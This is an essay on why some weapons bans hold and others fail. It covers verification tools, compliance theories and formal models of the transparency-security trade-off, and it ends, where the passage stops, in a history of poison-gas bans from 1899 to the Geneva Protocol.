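# Verification and Mutual Compliance: Why Some Weapons Bans Hold and Others Fail

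## What a weapons ban asks of states, and how compliance is checked

A weapons ban, or prohibition, forbids a weapon or an activity outright, whereas a limit lets a state keep a weapon up to an agreed number. Both are forms of arms control, in which rival states agree to restrain their armed forces. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counted about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states.

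A weapons ban is usually written into a treaty, and it may also be backed by a norm, which is a shared expectation about what states should not do, whether or not a treaty states it. A government can respect the norm without joining the treaty, and it can also sign the treaty without intending to comply.

No police force has authority over states to enforce a weapons ban. Inside a country, as the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2026) points out in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, the authorities can license dangerous technologies, inspect on suspicion and imprison offenders. Between countries, restrictions come about only when governments agree to them. Their motives vary. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes people who want disarmament for its own sake from people who want a steadier military balance or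 an edge over a particular rival. Whatever the motive, giving up a useful weapon is risky unless rivals give it up too, and a rival that has kept it has good reason to hide it.

### From research to use

A weapon passes through several stages, and a ban can forbid any of them. Alan Crawford described what outsiders might hope to observe at these stages in a chapter of *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments* (1992), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. His main examples follow, with use added as the final stage.

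| Stage | What outsiders may observe | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Laboratory equipment, special safety features, specialist staff, scientific papers | The work happens indoors, much of it has civilian value, and a state can control what its scientists publish |
| Testing | Craters, flight through the atmosphere, radio signals from a missile, launch sites | Sensors cannot cover every site all the time |
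| Production | Raw materials and power going in, waste and finished goods coming out | Roofs and disguised processes |
| Possession (deployment and storage) | Training in the open, depots, special fuelling or transport equipment | Armies conceal numbers and locations as a matter of habit |
| Transfer | Special transport, unusual security, contracts and shipping papers | A state controls movements within its own borders |
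| Use | Casualties, damage, residues | Conflicting or ambiguous evidence |

Violations are generally harder to detect the further they are from the use of a weapon, with research the hardest. An attack leaves victims, but the facts can still be in doubt. Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), recalls that a United Nations team went to Southeast Asia in 1982 to investigate "yellow rain", a suspected biological weapon, and returned with ambiguous results. A research programme may show no outward sign except a laboratory that looks like any other. To check a limit on research, Crawford wrote, inspectors might have to visit large numbers of facilities regularly and enter others on request, without refusal. In the process they would learn commercial and national secrets unrelated to the ban. Some people conclude that limits on research cannot be verified in practice.

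A total ban should make research easier to check than a partial one, because once a weapon is wholly illegal, nobody has an honest reason to keep work on it secret. Crawford was cautious about this argument because governments go on studying defences against banned weapons and do not want to reveal what they have learned, and because the research often serves permitted weapons or civilian products as well.

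Weapons activities generally get harder to detect from use back to research, but the order of the stages in between varies by weapon. Outsiders can often detect the test of a nuclear weapon or a long-range missile from far away, but can see only the roof of the factory that made it. A tank test, however, may be harder to spot than a tank production line. Inspectors have another reason to focus on production, because a state can skip tests and hide finished weapons, but it has to make them unless it buys them abroad. Crawford also thought an outright ban was often easier to check than a numerical limit. Checking a limit means counting small, mobile objects that an army is trying to conceal, while finding a single weapon is enough to prove that a state has broken a ban.

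The choice of stage also affects how much warning other states get. If a ban covers only use, its members may lawfully keep full arsenals, and the first violation can follow within hours of the decision. Under a ban on possession, a violator has to build the weapons first. A ban on development makes the violation begin even earlier, but evidence of development is harder to find. Breakout is a quick move from apparent compliance to a usable banned capability, and it need not be illegal until the last step. Ifft describes the worry that a country could use a lawful civilian nuclear programme to get close to a bomb, then withdraw from its treaty and finish the job. Drafters sometimes respond by covering many stages at once. The chemical weapons treaty, in the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons,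 or to make military preparations for using them, but it does not list research.

Research escapes partly because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. No state will outlaw fermenters, so a ban has to depend on what the equipment is for, which a photograph cannot show. Loose use of the word "capability" makes this problem worse. As Ifft observes, any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to manufacture biological weapons, which is no evidence that it has done so. A panel of government experts for the United Nations (2007) accepted that some violations involving dual-use goods may escape detection, and that investigators may be unable to confirm others as illicit even after finding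 them.

### Monitoring, verification and response

Monitoring is gathering information about what a state is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping the agreement. Other states' response to a violation is separate from both. Serge Sur, who edited the UNIDIR volume, treated the response as a logical consequence of verification but not as part of it. People often use "verification" for everything that happens after a treaty enters into force, which causes confusion.

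In practice, inspectors do the monitoring, while governments or the governing council of a treaty organisation judge compliance. Ifft explains that inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which keeps their visits less confrontational and allows for the fact that a sound judgement may need evidence from elsewhere. The judgement is also partly political. Instruments have known limits, but Daley stresses that politicians decide how much of the remaining doubt they can accept. Some doubt always remains, because inspectors may have missed the right building or come on the wrong day. An international body can therefore sometimes establish that a state has broken a ban, but it should be wary of certifying that a state has kept it.

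Responses to a violation range from a quiet request for clarification through rebukes and economic sanctions to military action. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties*, also include rewards for good behaviour. The response depends largely on how serious the violation is, which can be anything from a late form to a secret arsenal. According to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), settling compliance disputes often depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether the parties still see arms control as a way to deal with their security problems.

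### The tools

In most verification systems, states first declare what they hold and where, and others then check a selection of the entries. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) distinguishes a correct declaration, in which every entry is accurate, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by counting at the listed sites, but they need much wider access to test completeness because they have to look for things nobody has listed.

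Unilateral monitoring uses satellites, sensors and spies, and doesn't need the watched state's help. Treaties call the technical methods "national technical means", and the parties usually promise not to obstruct them. Unilateral monitoring favours rich states, although the United Nations panel noted that commercial satellite images had widened access. Governments also hesitate to share the evidence they collect, for fear of revealing how they got it. As a compromise, Ifft suggests that they direct international inspectors to a suspicious site without revealing the source.

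An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, with the host state's consent. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Verification and implementation* distinguishes baseline inspections, which establish a starting inventory, from the scheduled routine visits that follow. Under some treaties, inspectors have also been stationed permanently at factory gates. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice when one party suspects another and demands access, often to a site that should contain nothing forbidden. Calogero, Goldberger and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to a book on arms control, called the usefulness of on-site inspection "vastly overrated" and regarded verification as a whole as intelligence gathering directed at the terms of a treaty.

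Whistleblowers can expose violations, but no treaty can schedule their disclosures. A secret programme needs staff, and each person who joins might talk to a journalist or a foreign government. A tip may prove little by itself, but it can help inspectors decide where to look.

Mayhew and colleagues insist that these methods work only in combination. States have used them for decades in nuclear arms control, but use them less now. By April 2026 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired, with no replacement.

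### Evidence in both directions

A government that joins a ban needs evidence that its rivals are complying, and must also supply evidence of its own compliance. A state that complies but cannot show it may alarm its neighbours as much as one that cheats, and they may restart their own programmes because they believe it has already done so. Altmann describes the general pattern, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Each state arms for its own defence, the others see a threat and do the same, and all end up less secure. Secret research into defences against a banned weapon can start this cycle even if no state wants the weapon.

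False alarms are therefore harmful. Ifft writes that during the Cold War, overzealous critics mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. He argues that international inspectors must sometimes act as a "witness for the defense", reporting that they found no evidence for an accusation. Misplaced confidence is also dangerous. Vaynman points out that a state that wrongly counts on a rival's restraint, and so fails to match its new weapon, can end up worse off than if it had armed from the start.

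In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) note that states often negotiate without trusting the other side to comply, but they need some reason to think that it also gains from the deal. Giving inspectors more access can help them check compliance, but it can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider this problem the main reason arms control is so rare.

### Why a government might keep a ban

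Scholars and officials have offered several explanations of why a state that could cheat does not. Each explanation implies a different kind of failure, so they can be tested against the histories of particular weapons.

A government may comply because it expects others to catch it if it cheats. On this account, inspections work largely by deterrence, since they make discovery likelier and faster. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued, in a passage quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), that likely discovery deters even when no sanction follows, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. For example, a rival that learns of a secret weapons programme early can prepare a defence or build the same weapon. The account is weaker where discovery comes late, or where governments would rather not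 act on what they know, a reluctance Ifft thought had become common after the Cold War. If this account is right, bans without inspectors should be violated more often than bans with them.

A government may also comply out of reciprocity, keeping a rule because it fears that breaking it would lead others to break it too. Egel and Vaynman call a reciprocal violation, in secret or more commonly through formal withdrawal, the fundamental punishment for cheating in most cases. This punishment needs no court, since the injured state simply takes back the freedom it had given up, but it usually wrecks the agreement. It also suits a pair of rivals better than a treaty with a hundred members, where a state that resumes production to punish one cheat threatens every member that complied. Reciprocity should give the least protection to a victim that has nothing comparable to answer with.

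Stigma, the moral disgrace attached to a weapon, also penalizes its use or possession, even without inspection. Allies and voters may punish the government, or its own officers may balk at planning for the weapon. Ifft recommends more "name and shame", but for lesser failings such as missing declarations. Shaming that gets a government to submit a declaration may not stop it from acquiring a weapon it badly wants. Stigma also depends on violations being exposed, except where people inside the government share the revulsion. Still, if stigma is what makes bans hold, a ban should hold even where cheating would be easy and the victim could not retaliate.

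The remaining possibility is that the government did not much want the weapon. Chayes and Chayes, among others, were encouraged that states generally comply with their agreements with little enforcement, and they attributed most lapses to vague wording or limited means. Downs and colleagues replied with an analogy. A school board member hears about equally few mistakes at orchestra concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have been cut by three-quarters, and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the likelihood that her own district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and on this view most of those treaties require only modest departures from what the signatories would have done anyway. States will comply with a ban on a useless weapon whether or not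 anyone inspects, retaliates or disapproves. The informative cases are therefore those in which a government had a real use for the weapon and either did without it or signed the treaty and built it anyway.

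## When breaking a ban pays, and why states refuse inspectors

Suppose a government has a real use for a banned weapon and is deciding whether to build it in secret. If nobody finds out in time, it gains an advantage worth G. If others catch it, they arm in reply, impose sanctions or abandon an agreement it valued, leaving it worse off by L. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. Compliance brings zero, so the government does at least as well by complying when p is at least G/(G + L).

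When the value of the weapon (G) and the penalty for getting caught (L) are both 10, the threshold is 50%. If G rises to 90 and L stays at 10, the threshold rises to 90%. Inspectors who catch three in four violators are therefore good enough for the first ban but not for the second. The threshold stays below 100% as long as there is some penalty for getting caught. This is why Melman, an industrial engineer who studied disarmament inspection in the 1950s, could write that flawless inspection was neither attainable nor necessary.

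Detection counts towards p only if it comes early enough for others to respond before the violation confers an advantage. If inspectors would eventually uncover 90% of violations, but half of those only after the weapon was in service, p is 45%, which is too low to deter cheating even when G and L are equal. For the same reason, weapons that take longer to develop are easier to ban. If spies have a 20% chance each year of noticing a secret programme, a five-year programme has a 67% chance of being discovered before it finishes, compared with 20% for a one-year programme.

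No government can reliably estimate G or L. The arithmetic is still useful because it separates the effect of inspectors, who can raise p, from everything else that determines whether cheating is worthwhile.

### After detection

Inspectors do not control L, which depends on how other governments respond to a detected violation. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made this point while American and Soviet negotiators were preoccupied with detection techniques. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He returned to the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called this the fundamental question about compliance with arms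 control.

Iklé distinguished four consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that. Restoration alone can be a weak deterrent. If the injured state builds only what it would have built without the agreement, the violator loses the agreement's benefits but keeps its head start, and a government that never expected the agreement to last will not much mind losing those benefits.

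The violator also has to believe that its rivals will respond. Rearming costs the injured state money, and denouncing the treaty may mean losing other things it values. If a government sees only an even chance of a response, an L of 10 counts as 5, and with G at 10 the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. A response can also work slowly, as it did with the Krasnoyarsk radar, one of four violations examined in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. In 1983 American satellites found the unfinished Soviet radar at a site where the treaty limiting missile defences did not permit it. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout.

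### Why zero is harder to guard than a hundred

The gain from cheating depends partly on what everyone else is allowed to keep. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer and member of the American president's science advisory committee, examined this in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He estimated that anyone reconstructing a country's past production of nuclear explosive from physical evidence alone would be left with an uncertainty equal to 50 to 500 large weapons. Fifty hidden weapons would change little if both superpowers kept several hundred well-protected missiles, but under complete disarmament they would give their owner a nuclear monopoly. Wiesner concluded that a treaty permitting fairly large missile forces needs less assurance that no one has a small secret force than a treaty banning missiles altogether.

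Wiesner gave an example in which each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters. At the accuracy he assumed, an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. The attacker would therefore have to add 800 in secret, and he thought a fairly light inspection effort would detect them.

Inspectors are more likely to catch a large secret force than a small one, because they need to find only one missile to prove a violation. If each hidden missile has a 5% chance of being found, inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one out of fifty, but only about a 10% chance of finding at least one out of two. The very small violations they are most likely to miss matter most when other states have no missiles.

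This can be true even if Crawford is right that an outright ban is often easier to check than a numerical limit. Under a ban, finding a single weapon proves a violation, which raises p. But a ban also raises G, so a government's rivals need a higher p. The increase in G depends on the weapon. Two hidden nuclear bombs could destroy two cities, while two hidden gas shells would be useless to an army. Wiesner's argument is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and much weaker for weapons that matter only in large quantities.

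Wiesner wanted the superpowers to reduce their arsenals in stages, beginning with perhaps 100 to 400 nuclear weapons each and cutting further as inspectors gained experience. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sees a practical advantage in checking early, while a state has thousands of warheads and little incentive to falsify its records. If inspectors have confirmed those records for years, other states will find it easier to believe a later declaration that only a few weapons remain.

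### A ban without inspectors

The simple arithmetic treats cheating as a single bet, but a ban has to survive year after year. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the choice over many periods. State A watches state B, which may arm. In each period, A offers B a share of what they are disputing, and B decides whether to accept and whether to invest secretly in arms. A can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, all of them costly. Under a ban, B refrains from arming and A offers it a better share in return. If A discovers that B has invested in arms, A stops making the better offers and both states go back to behaving as they would without an agreement.

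Suppose A relies entirely on unilateral monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that a ban can then hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, always below 1 |
| λ | The chance that one period's investment gives B the weapon |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not yet produced the weapon |
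| S | The surplus from the ban: what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward |
| k | What one period's investment costs B |
| W | What B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon |
| V | What B can expect if A catches it and the ban collapses |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat: the chance of getting the weapon, multiplied by how much better off the weapon would make B, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks, which is the reward multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating. The effort succeeds with probability λ, and B then reveals the weapon to bargain with it. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A's monitoring detects it with probability τ. The assumption that B will reveal its weapon suits a nuclear bomb better than the germ arsenal that the Soviet Union kept secret.

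Suppose δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 8. If B has a 10% chance of completing the weapon in any one period, the right-hand side is 0.66 and the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the ban holds if τ is at least about 0.27. If B's chance is 20%, the two sides become 1.42 and 0.38 + 1.52τ, and τ must be at least about 0.68. In this example, doubling B's chance of completing the weapon means that monitoring must be about two and a half times as good.

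The required detection rate also depends on the prize, W − V, and the reward, S. With λ at 0.1, halving W − V to 4 cuts the rate to about 0.05, while halving S to 1 raises it to about 0.66. A ban that spares both states a great deal of expense and danger can therefore survive with rather poor monitoring.

These calculations hold the payoffs fixed while λ changes. Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix that V and S can change with λ in the full model. A state that arms quickly may extract more from its rival without a deal, and the rival may prefer to fight early.

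With the payoffs fixed, even perfect monitoring can't sustain a ban on a weapon that can be acquired quickly enough. Once λ passes about 0.26, the condition fails even when τ is 1. A notices every failed attempt, but B too often has the weapon before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman avoid such cases by assuming that periods are short, so that a state can finish only a little arming before its rival reacts. That assumption is reasonable for fleets and missile forces but more doubtful for a weapon that allows a very quick breakout.

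### What inspectors see besides the weapon

If satellites and spies fall short of the required detection rate, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Unrestricted access to any site at any time could make detection practically certain. Coe and Vaynman find that the two states can then always make a deal, even without trusting each other, as long as openness has no effect on how they would fare in a conflict. This holds however strong B's temptation and however slow A's military response. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and respond just as it would have without a treaty, so trying the treaty would leave it no worse off. If the treaty held, both states would save the cost of arming.

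Coe and Vaynman infer from the rarity of arms control that openness usually has a drawback. Access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns about its layout and defences, and may recruit an informant. A wants enough access to deter cheating, while B wants access narrow enough that A would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned. If even a short visit reveals a lot, no arrangement satisfies both.

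A's promises are as much of a problem as B's. A government can sincerely promise not to exploit what its inspectors see, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise, and its military planners will read the reports.

The trade-off is worse when inspectors need to visit more places and when those places hold more secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors would check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, which are few and large and work slowly. They might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on making the material into bombs, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The political system also matters, because a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less to reveal than one whose army runs the factories.

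On this account, a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that a state is breaking a ban. Iraq's rulers obstructed inspections largely because they feared for their own survival, but the American government took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that is breaking a ban can credibly cite the same fear, so an outside observer cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a state is complying.

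From 1946 to 1970, the United States repeatedly insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage, according to a study released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. Wiesner, writing in Daedalus, thought the Soviet fear had a sound military basis. The United States had more nuclear striking power and bases close to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union protected itself partly by hiding the location of important targets. American officials had similar worries in private. A 1951 CIA report, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

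Negotiators have looked for ways around the trade-off. The lawyer Louis Sohn proposed that inspectors search only part of each country at first, choosing the area unpredictably, and extend the search as disarmament proceeded. Another option is to use neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, although the state might suspect that some of them spy for a rival. Better satellites reduce the need for visits. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles designed narrower inspections that both superpowers could tolerate.

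### Battleships, aircraft and armies

Between the world wars, the same governments tried to limit navies, armies and aircraft at about the same time, but agreed on limits only for navies. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and they held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

Neither naval treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and journalists could follow the work. The British Admiralty expected to learn if a navy greatly exceeded its tonnage limit. It accepted that a small excess might go unnoticed, but did not worry much about that. In the model's terms, λ was low, τ was high, and the violations likely to escape detection had little effect on W.

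Counts of aircraft and soldiers were less useful. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription let a country quickly enlarge its army with men who were civilians when the count was taken. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian production ended and military production began.

Inspectors could have helped. After 1919 Allied officers had supervised the disarmament of Germany, and Britain and France both thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on air or land forces. Britain refused because, according to its internal papers, its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno treaty Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and inspection would have shown the French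 how little that guarantee was worth. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These papers make the case more persuasive than a correlation alone would, because they record officials refusing inspectors for the reason the theory gives. But the naval treaties set limits, not bans. A secret battleship would have added to a legal fleet, so the navies never faced Wiesner's problem of the last few weapons. The treaties also lapsed despite good monitoring, when political changes led Germany and Japan to abandon them.

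Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on manufacturing all motor vehicles, civilian and military, would have been much easier to check, because any working truck factory would have proved a violation. But the powers would have had to give up trucks and tractors as well as tanks. Bans on dual-use technologies often involve a similar tradeoff, because a broader ban is easier to check but sacrifices more civilian uses.

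Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to Iraq and the Cold War, and they note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and other obstacles may have been enough to prevent a deal in some cases. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that rivals must want an agreement before verification matters. In his view, Cold War leaders took the danger seriously only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and today's great powers have had no comparable scare. A leader who seems eager for arms control also invites the other side to demand concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine. Leaders who think this way see S as small.

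### Which technologies resist control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain why the trade-off is harsher for some weapons than for others. Nearly all military technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little, and they break dual use down into two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions come from the same kind of production line, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be turned into the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Cheap and versatile technologies tend to spread furthest. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and the more widely the technology is used, the more unrelated secrets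 that access could expose.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, so the total is 29 episodes, which fall into four zones.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, and space technology before 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft, tanks and artillery. States rely on unilateral monitoring or restrict what inspectors may see. |
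| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often accept them. | 5 episodes, the "dead zone". Checking requires wide access, and wide access exposes too much. |

Nuclear technology shows why integration should be treated as a separate dimension. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose without going inside. But nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspectors who visit them learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Many governments have therefore admitted nuclear inspectors.

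The five cases in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Space technology moved there from the easiest zone. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what the Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. The Soviet side wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal enough to create an unacceptable risk.

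The pattern fits the theory, but the fit depends heavily on how the researchers classify each case. They class aircraft as a technology whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, yet interwar governments gave up on air limits partly because they could not separate bombers from airliners. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of military missiles into hardened silos, which set them apart from space launchers on open pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The two changes came within a few years of each other, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

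Biotechnology is the hardest case to classify fairly. States did agree on a treaty banning biological weapons, although the theory predicts that agreements in the dead zone will fail. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support, arguing that its serious verification problems make it a flawed institution. But if both the absence of a treaty and a treaty without verification support the theory, very little could count against it. The naval treaties had no inspectors either, and nobody treats them as failures for that reason.

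A better argument for counting the biological treaty is that Vaynman and Volpe set out to explain the constraints on what states can agree, and one would expect a treaty with no inspectors where inspection is both necessary and unacceptable. The treaty therefore supports the claim that states cannot readily verify a ban on this kind of technology, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that they will not ban it. The zone contains only five cases, so reclassifying one matters to the result.

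For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use a capability rather than who may have it. Attacks are easier to observe than laboratories, but other states can respond only after the damage has occurred.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter checks?

If governments matched verification to the gain from cheating, they would inspect the most dangerous weapons most closely. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100, based on the number of verification methods, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, provisions for unilateral monitoring, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

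| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
| New START | Its successor between the United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
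| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. But the biological treaty, which covers one of the most feared classes of weapon, scores near the bottom, and Open Skies, which limits no weapon, scores above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these outliers better than danger. The United States and the Soviet Union could each insist on access because each had something comparable to offer in return, and treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

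These numbers are a rough guide at best. The team produced them at a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weights itself, giving the most weight to the number of methods and the depth of access. The rankings shift when users change the weights in its online tool. Bans with the same low score can also differ in the chance of undetected cheating, because states may leave out inspectors when satellites suffice, when nobody much wants the weapon, or when no government would let the inspectors in.

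### What a good record of compliance proves

A verification score measures the tools a treaty provides, but states mostly comply whether those tools are strong or weak. If Chayes and Chayes are right that most breaches are not deliberate, clarification and technical help will do more good than threats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that compliance is high only because most treaties require little. They judged an agreement's depth by how much it makes states change what they would otherwise have done. They argued that states gain more by breaking deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger penalties.

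Coe and Vaynman's condition formalizes the point Downs and his colleagues made. If the weapon adds little to B's prospects, or costs more than it is worth, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the ban holds without monitoring. Coe and Vaynman exclude these cases by assuming that B would arm without a deal, so their model covers only the kind of agreement that Downs and his colleagues thought informative.

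Coe and Vaynman also leave false alarms out of their model by assuming that A sometimes misses a violation but never sees one that isn't there. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a ban harder to sustain, because a state might comply and be punished anyway. If many breaches are honest mistakes, as Chayes and Chayes argue, governments that punish each one automatically will destroy agreements that both sides wanted to keep. Having time to ask questions before responding therefore helps, although it also gives a real violator longer to finish.

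For weapons bans, Downs and his colleagues have the stronger case. Confusion over a vague clause can explain a missed reporting deadline, but not a secret weapons factory. Their test is hard to apply, however, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Historians have to infer it from evidence such as military plans and cabinet papers, which governments rarely release until decades later.

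## Poison gas: from a ban on use to a ban on possession

During both world wars, governments with large stocks of poison gas argued in writing about whether to use it, and historians have read those papers. States have tried increasingly broad rules against gas, from a ban on using certain gas shells in 1899 to a ban on possessing gas weapons in 1993.

### The Hague declaration and Ypres

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most of the European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and it lapsed if any other state entered the war. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no reason to think gas crueller than other weapons.

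The wording left two gaps. It did not cover shells that also carried shrapnel or explosive, because spreading gas was not their only purpose. German gunners fired such shells, filled with irritants, from October 1914. It also did not cover gas released from cylinders, because no projectile was involved. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine onto the French lines. German officials maintained that the attack broke no promise, and added that the French had used tear gas first.

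The chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German command had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves to exploit it. Britain retaliated with gas at Loos five months later, on 25 September, and some of it drifted back over British troops. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German commander, had warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the prevailing wind blew towards the German trenches.

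The prospect of retaliation did not deter Germany from using gas in 1915, probably because retaliation looked distant. Germany had by far the largest chemical industry in Europe, and a head start could be a large advantage. After it introduced mustard gas in July 1917, the French took eleven months to use their own and the British took fourteen. By the end of the war, gas had injured more than a million people and killed perhaps 90,000, but it had not decided the outcome.

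### The Geneva Protocol and the right to reply

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 removed the loophole by forbidding the use of poisonous gas in war by any means, and it also banned the use of germ weapons. It did not restrict making or storing these weapons. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others reserved the right, when they joined, to use gas against an enemy that used it first. For them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and they relied on their own stockpiles to enforce it.

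A ban on use can work without inspectors because victims can report an attack and the gas leaves physical evidence. Mustard gas blisters the skin, nerve agents shrink the pupils, and chemists can analyse unexploded shells and contaminated soil. The attacked army also has good reason to publicise what happened. Use is harder to prove mainly where the attacker controls the ground afterwards or the agent disperses quickly, as chlorine does.

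A gas attack is almost certain to be detected, but always too late to prevent the attacker's gain. In the arithmetic for secret weapons programmes, a violator caught in time loses the gain G and suffers the penalty L. An army that attacks with gas keeps its gain even if it is discovered, so the attack is worth G − pL, where p is now the chance of discovery at any time. If G is 10 and L is 5, a two-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a secret programme, but a gas attack is worthwhile even if discovery is certain. A ban on use therefore depends almost entirely on how others respond to an attack.

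### Who used gas, and against whom

| Attacker and opponent | Could the opponent reply in kind? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Britain, 1915 | Not for some months | Germany attacked with gas, and its enemies replied |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used mustard gas from aircraft |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Japan used gas repeatedly |
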